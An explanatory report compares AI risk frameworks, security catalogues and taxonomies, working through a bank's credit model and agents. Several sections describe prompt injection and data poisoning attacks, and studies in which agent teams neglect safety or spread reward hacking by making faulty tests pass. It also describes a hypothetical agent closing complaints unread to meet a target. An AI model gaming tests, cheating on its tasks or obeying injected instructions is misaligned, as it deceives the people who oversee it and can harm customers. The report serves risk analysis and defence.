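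The bank also prepares the technical documentation and the monitoring plan, carries out its own conformity assessment and declares that the model complies. As the deployer, it must assess the model's effect on applicants' fundamental rights, and the Omnibus lets it refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the work. After launch, a national authority supervises the model. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole charge of many systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, except certain systems that financial institutions provide.

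If the model breaks discrimination law, the bank probably has a serious incident to report. Under Article 73, banks that already have equivalent reporting duties need to report only incidents like this one, which breach fundamental-rights law. A model that simply became worse at predicting repayment for everyone would probably not count as a serious incident, though Article 72 would still require the bank to notice the decline. The authority can order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is lower than the 7% of global turnover that Dhiman gives as the Act's maximum, which applies to prohibited practices.

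| | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard, open to certification | Binding law |
| What it governs | The handling of risk over a system's life | The organisation's management system | The system's purpose and each company's role |
| How it treats risk | The organisation measures it in context | The organisation assesses it, along with effects on people | The law lists high-risk uses in advance |
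| What the bank does about the gap | Compares it with its own tolerance and decides | Follows and records a set process | Takes measures against unlawful bias |
| Main documents | Risk register, test results, decisions | Statement of Applicability, risk and impact assessments, audit records | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity, logs, monitoring plan, rights assessment |
| Who checks | The bank | An accredited certification body | The bank before launch, a national authority afterwards |
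| If the bank fails | No direct penalty | Correction, possible loss of certificate | Corrective orders, withdrawal, fines |
| Start date | January 2023 | December 2023 | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

None of the three frameworks sets a maximum acceptable gap. A bank that wants one would have to wait for the technical standards that support the Act, and these may not set one either. ISO/IEC 42001, which is voluntary, is the only one of the three that brings in an outsider before launch, and that outsider mainly examines the bank's process. The Act has stronger penalties, but for credit scoring it relies on the bank's own assessment of its compliance until an authority investigates.

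If the bank instead buys a general-purpose chatbot and repurposes it to score applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The original provider can do this with a sentence in its terms, and a bank that ignores that sentence would have to prove compliance without the original provider's help.

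### Are the three interchangeable?

Even Dhiman, who objects that crosswalks make the frameworks look interchangeable, lines up their requirements in a table. The monitoring row places Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act beside NIST's Manage function and Clauses 9 and 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, all of which concern what happens after a system enters use.

Suppose the bank's logs show that the gap between the two groups has grown from 10 to 14 points over a year. Article 72 requires the bank to judge whether the model still meets the Act's requirements. Under NIST's framework, the bank would judge whether the gap exceeds the tolerance it has set. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the main issue is whether the management system detected the change and the bank responded. A bank that spotted the gap, discussed it and set a date for review might satisfy an ISO auditor, stay within a generous tolerance of 15 points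 and still break the law. Article 73 may also require the bank to tell the authorities, a duty that has no equivalent in NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

The documents also differ in legal force. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a system complies with the AI Act, and Dhiman calls treating it as proof of compliance a category error. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard can benefit from a presumption that its system meets the matching legal requirements. European bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then formally recognises them. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them, and their late arrival was one reason for the Omnibus.

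The two approaches to risk can also produce opposite results. Our bank's credit model would still be legally high-risk even if the bank eliminated the gap. The customer-service assistant from the one-cent case is not on the Annex III list, although it could send customers to a fraudster who empties their accounts. A contextual assessment might well rank the assistant as more dangerous. Critics of the Act's list similarly object that a fixed category may not match the harm a system causes in practice. The Act's defenders can reply that a company cannot get its system off a list by producing a favourable measurement. Dhiman advises recording the legal, contextual and organisational verdicts separately and never averaging them.

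Crosswalks are therefore useful for finding related requirements across frameworks but unreliable as proof of compliance. NIST publishes some, and they would save time for a bank moving from one framework to another. But meeting a requirement in one framework does not mean the bank has met the related requirements in the others.

### The case for a shared control library

Dhiman identifies five areas where the frameworks overlap: they cover a system's whole life, centre on risk management, require documentation, call for human oversight and increasingly deal with suppliers. An organisation such as a bank could therefore handle these areas with one library of controls instead of running three separate programmes. Each control would link to the clause, subcategory or article that requires it and to the evidence that the organisation has carried it out.

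For the credit model, the library might contain one control for bias testing, with test data and results that serve all three frameworks. Its entry would record three separate conclusions: whether the gap is within the bank's tolerance, whether the bank followed its procedure, and whether the model meets Article 10. When the Omnibus moved the deadline, the bank would have had to change only a date in the entry, not the test. A bank with three separate registers would risk running the test three times on slightly different data and getting results that its teams could not reconcile.

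Dhiman suggests using the ISO standard as the overall structure, NIST's functions as the method and the AI Act as the minimum where it applies. This approach suits a large company that already has ISO certificates. A small lender with one model might do better to start with the legal requirements and borrow NIST's method where it helps, since a certifiable management system would be a lot of work to build for a single model.

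The case for a shared library rests on reasoning so far. Dhiman proposes comparing a company that uses one with a company that runs separate programmes, to measure how many duplicate controls and documents the library removes and how many gaps it detects, but has not done so. Sharing also carries a risk. If the bank's only bias test omits part-time workers, all three programmes will have the same gap, whereas one of three separate tests might have included them. A shared library still seems the better default, provided the bank shares evidence across the programmes and draws a separate conclusion for each.

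### Adapting the frameworks to sectors

General frameworks leave many details for each industry to work out. NIST addresses this with profiles, which its *AI Risk Management Framework* describes as implementations of the functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting. For example, a lending profile could turn the general aim of explainable outputs into a testable requirement, such as that the model produce the specific reasons US law already requires lenders to give people they refuse.

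Finance has gone furthest in this direction in the United States. In February 2026 the US Treasury published a framework that adapts NIST's approach to financial firms. The OCC's framework, described earlier, is for the examiners who supervise national banks, so a bank may encounter it in an examination even if the bank never adopted any framework itself.

NIST also plans a profile for critical infrastructure, which will have to address different priorities. A bank that distrusts its credit model can switch it off and have staff assess applications for a week. A power grid operator may not be able to switch off a system that balances supply and demand unless something else can take over at once. To meet the same subcategory on being able to deactivate a system, the grid operator would need a tested fallback that the bank could do without.

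The EU adapts its rules through legislation. Article 72 lets financial institutions build the monitoring duties into plans they already keep under financial services law, if the protection is equivalent. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product laws protect people well enough for the AI Act's own requirements to be limited. It also moves machinery almost entirely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 to avoid a gap between the two laws.

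## What do AI security frameworks add, and do they cover agents?

NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act all call for risk assessment but leave the method largely to the organisation. Huwyler (2025) criticises all three for this in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*. Article 15 of the AI Act names several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, but doesn't specify a defence. Security catalogues supply some of the missing detail by listing particular attacks or weaknesses, and several match these to controls.

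### Four attacks and their controls

- Data poisoning corrupts what a model learns from. Someone who slips false repayment records into a bank's training data could teach its credit model to approve a certain type of fraudulent applicant. The bank can check where its data and downloaded models come from, and limit who may change them.
- Prompt injection is the attack in the one-cent payment. Filters miss some hidden instructions, so it is safer also to limit what the system can do after reading text from strangers.
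- Model theft means copying a model, either by taking the file that holds its learned parameters or by asking it so many questions that the answers can train an imitation. Access controls protect the file, and limits on the number of questions make imitation slower and easier to notice.
- Leakage of private data occurs when a model reveals something about the records it learned from, or passes one user's information to another. Some attackers only want to know whether a certain person's record was in the training data. A bank can remove personal data that the model does not need and restrict what the system may retrieve for each user.

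### What each catalogue lists

The catalogues differ mainly in what each entry describes. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free software security guidance, would file the one-cent payment under prompt injection, as a weakness in the bank's assistant. ATLAS, a database that the US research non-profit MITRE maintains, would list it as a technique the fraudster uses. The AI Controls Matrix, from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, lists control objectives, and the bank would look there for the ones on checking inputs and outputs.

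Google's Secure AI Framework matches risks to controls and divides the work between the company that makes a model and the company that uses it. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes outcomes, such as detecting an attack and recovering from it, without prescribing how to achieve them.

| Catalogue | What one entry is | Main users | Main omission |
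|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft, December 2025) | An outcome to reach | Security managers who follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Detailed controls, which NIST is preparing separately |
| OWASP Top 10 lists for language-model applications (2025) and agentic applications (December 2025) | A weakness | Developers and testers | Machine learning outside language models |
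| MITRE ATLAS | An attacker's technique | Security analysts and teams that simulate attacks | Failures without an attacker |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix (July 2025) | A control objective | Cloud providers and the customers that vet them | How an attack unfolds |
| Google Secure AI Framework (2023, extended to agents in 2025) | A risk with its controls | Companies that build or buy models | An outside check that the controls work |

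Huwyler objects that ATLAS concentrates on malicious intent and largely excludes drift, unfairness and unintended behaviour. It would be little help if the bank's assistant quoted an old fee because nobody had updated its documents. Huwyler also notes that OWASP's list for language models neglects other kinds of machine learning, so it would be a poor guide to a conventional credit model. These omissions matter little to a bank that uses more than one catalogue.

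But combining catalogues takes care. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) pairs OWASP's "Unbounded Consumption" with the ATLAS technique "Denial of AI Service". The OWASP weakness is a system with no effective limit on its use, whereas the ATLAS technique is an attacker's attempt to overload a system. An assistant stuck in a loop could run up a large bill with no attacker involved, and a team that looked only for the ATLAS technique might miss the problem. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (2026), a report by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the field still needs clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses and adding them to the systems that already track software flaws.

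### The unfinished NIST profile

Of the catalogues, NIST's profile would fit most easily into an existing security department. Megas and colleagues organised it around the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general guide to managing security risks. They considered how each outcome applies to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

Where AI makes no difference to an outcome, the draft states that standard practice applies. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) gives the example of encryption, which works the same way for a model's parameters as for other stored data. Some commenters wanted NIST to replace the phrase, because "standard practice" means different things in different organisations and may hide places where AI does change the risk. NIST now prefers to say that it identified no considerations specific to AI, which is a narrower claim.

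NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft profile. Readers found its three priority levels unclear, and NIST would rather drop them than refine them. It argues that a hospital and a shop would rank the outcomes differently, and that the ranking might conflict with NIST's other profiles and would soon be out of date. These are good reasons, but without the levels, a small bank with one security engineer would lose the profile's advice on where to start.

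By mid-November 2026 NIST had renamed the project, and the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), expects that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a benchmark for diligence. For now, they could cite only a preliminary draft, which NIST plans to change substantially.

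### How large are the security gaps?

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure what general frameworks leave out. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI framework; ALTAI, a self-assessment list from the European Commission's expert group; and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). They recorded a "concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken an organisation's security. One concern was that NIST's framework doesn't define the term "acceptable limits".

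One paper identifies 136 concerns. According to its abstract, NIST's framework does not address 69.23% of the identified risks, and 80% of the high-risk concerns about the ICO toolkit remain unresolved. The figure for ALTAI is 75%.

The formula does not support those descriptions. The researchers rated each concern for probability, from 1 to 5, and for severity, from 1 to 4, and used the two ratings to assign one of four risk levels. They then calculated:

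*Gap percentage* = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns found) × 100

This figure is the share of concerns that the researchers considered serious. They labeled every serious concern "unaddressed" without separately checking whether the framework deals with it. A framework with 100 concerns, 50 of them serious, would score 50% and look better than one with only two concerns, both serious, which would score 100%, even though the first has 25 times as many serious concerns.

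The percentages also don't match the ratings in the paper's text. Madhavan and colleagues rate 49 of the 78 concerns about NIST's framework (63%) as high or extremely high, compared with 17 of 28 for ALTAI (61%) and 19 of 30 for the ICO toolkit (63%), so the three documents are nearly tied on these ratings. A looser cut-off for "high" may explain the mismatch.

These figures depend almost entirely on judgement. The five researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, but they could all have been too strict. Four industry experts reviewed a subset, taking about 65 minutes each on average, and their review led the researchers to drop 12 concerns. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the risk ratings are subjective and that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were never meant as security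 standards.

The study illustrates its concerns about NIST with incidents including the 2015 Anthem data breach and a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. Both happened years before NIST published its framework, so they cannot show what happens to an organisation that follows it. The study is decent evidence that NIST's wording is loose, but its percentages are of very little use for judging how secure a compliant bank would be.

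Huwyler instead sets out how to express an AI threat as a sum of money. The taxonomy has nine groups of threats, including misuse, poisoning, drift and theft of intellectual property, and links each group to types of loss. A bank would pick a threat, write a scenario such as "an outsider injects instructions through a payment reference", and estimate how often it will happen and what it will cost. If the bank expects 200 attempts a year, with one in ten succeeding and each success costing €3,000, its expected loss is €60,000 a year. Huwyler recommends using probability distributions instead of single figures, and simulating the losses many times.

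The bank cannot use the taxonomy to estimate how many attempts to expect, and public records are a poor source. Huwyler fitted each of 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 into one of the taxonomy's nine categories, but the categories are so broad that this is a weak test. Misuse, which includes deepfakes and disinformation as well as prompt injection, accounted for 61% of the incidents, and unreliable outputs for 27%. Bias and drift had low counts, which Huwyler suspects is because companies often do not disclose such failures. If so, a bank that set its budget by public incident counts would spend too little on them.

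### Whose permissions does an agent hold?

A bank's chatbot that only answers questions can mislead a customer. If the bank also lets it issue refunds, it becomes an agent that can lose the bank's money directly, so the bank has to decide whose authority the agent uses.

Suppose an employee who can refund up to €500 asks an agent to settle a complaint. If the agent uses the employee's login, it can do anything the employee can do, including actions unrelated to the complaint. Every action appears in the log under the employee's name, so an investigator cannot tell whether the employee or the agent issued a suspicious refund.

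If the agent has its own account, the log is clearer. But the bank may give that account wide access so that the agent can serve the whole department. An employee with a €500 limit could then get a €5,000 refund by asking the agent for it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own greater authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

A common remedy is to give the agent its own identity and limit it, for each task, to actions that both it and the person asking are allowed to take. The permission expires when the task ends, and the log records both names. This would limit the damage from prompt injection but not prevent it. A fraudster who hijacked the agent during a €40 complaint could steal at most what the bank had authorised for that complaint.

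Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists what organisations most often requested when NIST invited advice on securing agents: a profile or set of controls specific to agents, a layer of fixed rules to enforce policy, and agent identities with narrow credentials. The Better Identity Coalition wants any discussion of agent security to start with identity, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

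Other filings addressed what counts as a failure. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The one-cent case raises the same problem, because the assistant was allowed to read the payment and answer the customer. A filing from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%. At 50,000 requests a month, 99.9% would allow 50 failures a month, and 99.999% would allow one every two months.

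### What happens when agents work together?

Identity and permissions mostly concern one agent at a time. Two studies from November 2026 found that teams of agents can misbehave even when every agent is authorised and nobody is attacking them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both goals for these patients, so each run showed which goal the agents favoured.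 The researchers typically ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

Teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, wrote programs that caught far fewer cases than a single agent's did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A bank could not predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

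Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent looks after only its own part of the work. They had another model check the transcripts for three behaviours, which were testing the finished program, noticing harm and trying to fix it. On the sepsis task, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

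Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did adding a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 24 points for using a single agent. On the news task, Opus 4.6 teams using it still fell about 8 points short of a single agent.

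All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently. The study also treats the single agent's choice between lives and costs as the right one. Most people would probably agree in the sepsis case, but there is no such obvious right choice for a bank that must choose between stopping fraud and serving customers quickly.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, spreads between agents. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave them programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. Agents could respond honestly by accepting the failure or reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by making the test pass anyway.

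Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the shared record went on to cheat. Agents in some teams cheated without seeing an example, with 33% cheating in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this first-round cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated.

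Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings worked better, but only if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. When an honest agent warned the team about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record already marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

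These rates depend heavily on the set-up. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. So 94% is not a rate to expect from agent teams in general, but Vaid's results show that testing one agent alone can miss the problem. Similarly, an agent at a bank might close complaints unread to meet a target. If the case system marks those complaints "resolved", other agents that read the records may do the same.

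### Does the guidance for agents cover this?

The newer guidance covers agents' identities and permissions better than it covers their behaviour in teams. OWASP's list for agentic applications includes misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and insecure communication between agents. NIST has added an index of attacks on agents to its draft catalogue of attacks. It is also strengthening the Cyber AI Profile's coverage of agents and zero trust, the principle that a system should verify every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network. Commenters on the profile suggested minimum standards for agents' privileges and for telemetry.

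Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, set points at which a person must approve an action, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train users. The framework also recommends testing agents together as well as separately, which could expose problems like those in the two studies.

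*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for future standards to cover whether agents stick to their task, what the boundaries of their actions are and how they communicate. It lists collusion between agents among the emerging risks. But Srinivasan's programmers kept to their assigned modules and problems in the system as a whole went unfixed, even though the programmers were not colluding and no attacker had hijacked them.

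This conflicts with the usual advice on permissions. A safety lead that can change any file helped the teams, but it is also the agent an attacker would most like to control. A bank might let the lead read everything and block a release, but not edit files. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement. In the closest one they tried, programmers had to report safety concerns to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task.

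Vaid's results also complicate the advice to log everything. Auditors need a record of rejected work, but agents that can read the record may copy the cheats in it. The bank could keep a full log for auditors and show its agents only approved work, though Vaid leaves the effect of removing rejected cheats to future research. Approved work is safe to show only if the approval is reliable, and Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

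A bank could also give each new task to a fresh agent. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The measure is easy to adopt, but the evidence comes from a single model on programming problems, so the bank would still have to test it on its own agents with the shared records they will use.

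## Which risks do the frameworks name, and which do they leave out?

Most general frameworks have no heading for the failures that Srinivasan and Vaid found in teams of agents. This is partly because such teams are new. But each framework also divides up risk in its own way, and any division makes some risks easier to find than others.

### By source, harm, use or attack

ISO/IEC 42001 lists sources of risk, such as poor training data. NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its framework, mostly lists harms. The EU AI Act lists uses of AI, and most security catalogues list attacks or weaknesses. AI TRiSM lists tools, so a company has to decide for itself which risks to use them against.

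The choice affects how a bank would find that its credit model refuses some ethnic groups more often than others. With a list of sources, the bank would check its training data, which leaves out everyone it turned down. With a list of harms, it would look for unfair discrimination. A list of uses would flag the model but not the gap between groups. A list of attacks has no entry for the problem, because nobody attacked the model. The attack catalogues do cover the one-cent payment, but the EU's list of high-risk uses does not.

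### A common list

The MIT AI Risk Repository is an attempt to combine such lists. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built it from other people's published classifications, which sometimes used the same word, such as "privacy", for different things.

The researchers searched academic databases, followed citations to and from the documents they found, and asked the people who wrote those documents to suggest others. According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), they identified, from more than 17,000 records, 43 classifications containing over 700 risks. They copied out each risk with a quotation and page number, and coded it as the source presented it.

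The repository's system for sorting risks began with the existing classification that fitted best. Its categories were changed whenever a risk did not fit, until they worked. The repository has two taxonomies because some sources describe broad causes ("Humans create dangerous AI by mistake") and others describe specific hazards ("Noisy Training Data"), which one classification could not cover.

The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each category has an "other" option for unclear cases. In a 2025 version with 1,612 risks from 65 documents, the documents attribute 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to humans, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These figures reflect what the documents list, not how often harm happens. A document that splits fraud into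 ten entries adds ten times as much to the totals as one that lists it once.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. The only subdomain added since the first version is multi-agent risk, which covers conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems. The version of *The AI risk repository* published in March 2026 (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks.

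### NIST's twelve risks beside the other lists

NIST released the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. It names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Confabulation: false statements that a model presents with confidence.
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm.
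- Data privacy: leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about it.
- Environmental impacts: the energy and other resources that models consume.
- Harmful bias or homogenisation: unequal treatment, and outputs that are too much alike.
- Human-AI configuration: ways of combining people and AI that lead to over-reliance, emotional attachment or unjustified distrust.
- Information integrity: content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns.
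- Information security: attacks on AI systems, and AI that makes hacking easier.
- Intellectual property: copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content, such as sexual images of people who did not consent.
- Value chain and component integration: data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked.

The table shows these beside the other lists. Several items would fit in more than one row. For example, information security also belongs under misuse, and confabulation is also a failure of reliability.

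| MIT domain | NIST's twelve risks | ISO/IEC 42001 risk sources | EU AI Act uses | AI TRiSM layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Harmful bias or homogenisation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content | Machine learning (data quality) | Education; employment; essential services, including credit; law enforcement; migration; courts | Run-time inspection |
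| Privacy and security | Data privacy; information security | Machine learning (data poisoning) | Biometrics | Information governance; run-time inspection; infrastructure |
| Misinformation | Confabulation; information integrity | None | Influencing elections | Run-time inspection |
| Malicious actors and misuse | CBRN information or capabilities | None | No high-risk use, but a ban on making child sexual abuse material | Run-time inspection |
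| Human-computer interaction | Human-AI configuration | Level of automation | No high-risk use, but a ban on harmful manipulation | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Environmental impacts; intellectual property | None | Employment (managing workers) | None |
| System safety, failures and limitations | Value chain and component integration | Complex environment; lack of transparency; hardware; life cycle; technology readiness | Critical infrastructure | AI governance; run-time inspection |

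Some empty cells are less serious than they look. ISO/IEC 42001 omits misinformation because it lists sources of risk and misinformation is a result, but an organisation could still identify it through the standard's impact assessment. The list of uses in the EU's AI Act covers little misuse, but the Act has separate rules for the most powerful models. The code of practice for their developers, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks to assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

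In AI TRiSM, by contrast, run-time inspection appears in five rows but guarantees little in any of them, because the tool enforces only the policy the company has written. If the bank never writes a rule about hateful content, for example, the tool won't act on it.

NIST lists few risks in the last row, which is the repository's largest domain, with 26% of the risks in the 2025 version. None of NIST's twelve risks is about an AI system pursuing its own goals. NIST chose to focus on risks with existing evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems. That was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. The repository counts reward hacking as one way such goals can arise, and Vaid has since measured how reward hacking spreads between agents.

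### How much does one framework cover?

When the repository first appeared in August 2024, the average document in it mentioned only 34% of the 23 subdomains. Nearly a quarter of the documents mentioned less than 20%, and the most comprehensive mentioned 70%.

The average hardly changed in the 2025 version, at 8 of 24 subdomains (33%). Slattery and colleagues still say the most comprehensive document covers 70% of subdomains, but they also say it covers 19 of the 24, which is 79%. The 70% figure is probably left over from the first version, since 16 of 23 is 70%.

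Using several documents helps a good deal, but more for some risks than others. Based on the 2025 percentages, a bank that picked three of the 65 documents at random would find about 16 of the 24 subdomains on average. It would almost certainly find unfair discrimination, which 63% of documents mention, but would have only about a one in seven chance of finding multi-agent risk. Multi-agent risk accounts for about 50 entries, or 3% of all the risks, but these come from only about three documents, or 5% of the total.

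### What laws and policies cover

Lawmakers may have different priorities from the people who write lists of risks. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) checked this by applying MIT's categories to AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains the archive.

The pilot covered more than 950 documents, so the researchers used a language model to classify them. According to CSET, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small test set for a collection this large.

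CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update on 9 April 2026 that covers more than 1,000 documents. The newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven (2026), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that the researchers replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one (no, minimal or good coverage) and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident.

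The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository and the map, names the five subdomains covered by the most documents and the five covered by the fewest. The table compares these lists with the 65 documents in the repository's 2025 version.

| Subdomain | Share of the 65 risk documents that mention it | Place in the governance map |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 59% | Top five |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Top five |
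| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 37% | Top five |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | Top five |
| Governance failure | 30% | Top five |
| Concentration of power | 41% | Bottom five |
| Environmental harm | 38% | Bottom five |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 35% | Bottom five |
| Multi-agent risk | 5% | Bottom five |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Bottom five |

Of the five least-covered risks, multi-agent risk and AI welfare rarely appear in either the risk documents or the governance documents. The risk documents do warn about the other three. For example, they mention concentration of power more often than attacks on AI systems, whereas the governance documents cover attacks far more. Lawmakers are therefore unlikely to have missed these three for lack of warning. They may have thought AI law was the wrong place to address them, or found them too hard to regulate.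 The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is in policy debate and how easily it fits existing legal concepts.

The map also sorts documents by six stages of an AI system's life. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the documents mention risks most often at the deployment stage and the operation and monitoring stage, and give little coverage to the collection and processing of data. The five subdomains mentioned most often overall appear at every stage, while societal risks and those specific to the most advanced models tend to appear at only a few.

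The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that governance concentrates on controls applied late in an AI system's life cycle and should act earlier. This is good advice for the credit model, because the bank could have checked whose repayment records it lacked before training the model. However, the finding may partly reflect who the documents are for. Public administration was among the sectors with the most coverage in the pilot, and a government office that buys a finished system has no training data to collect.

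### How far to trust the map

Most documents in AGORA are in English and were written by US government bodies, mainly federal ones. Many are proposals, so a bill that never passed can count as much as a law in force. Users of the map can filter for enacted documents, but that does not isolate binding rules. For example, AGORA's entry for NIST's framework labels it "enacted", although it is voluntary.

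The classifier also tends to find coverage that is not there when a document contains language about governance. This casts most doubt on the score for governance failure, which was the highest of all 24 subdomains in the pilot. MIT defines governance failure as regulation and oversight that cannot keep pace with AI. A bill that creates an oversight office contains a lot of governance language, whether or not it addresses that problem.

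The results for the least-covered risks are probably more reliable, because a classifier that is too generous would overstate their coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative treats all the patterns as provisional and is still working on a systematic validation study.

Even correct coverage scores are weak evidence of enforcement. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores policies by risk category and reserves its top score of 3 for provisions with enforcement. Only 2% of its scores are 3s, and nearly all of those belong to the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the post, even a 3 does not mean a policy is good.

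### Is a missing category a defect?

Slattery, who leads the repository project, worries that decision-makers will consult an incomplete overview, miss something important and "develop collective blind spots". Soroush Pour, who heads the testing company Harmony Intelligence and co-authored the repository, says testers who do not know a risk exists will not design a test for it. On this view, everyone who relies on a widely used framework will overlook the risks it omits.

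The opposite view is that a framework should cover what its users can act on. The OCC's framework for bank examiners has 16 components, including privacy, vendor risk and internal audit. None is devoted to AI's energy use or its effect on artists, and an examiner who raised either would have less time to check whether the bank tests its credit model. A document could get a perfect coverage score by mentioning each of the 24 subdomains in a sentence, but it would be of little use.

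A specialised framework can reasonably leave out a risk only if another document covers it and someone is responsible for acting on it. By that standard, the OCC can safely leave energy use to others. Leaving out multi-agent risk is harder to justify, because a bank that runs teams of agents is best placed to test them, yet most of the frameworks it is likely to use offer little guidance on this. Singapore's framework for agents is an exception, as it includes advice to test agents together.

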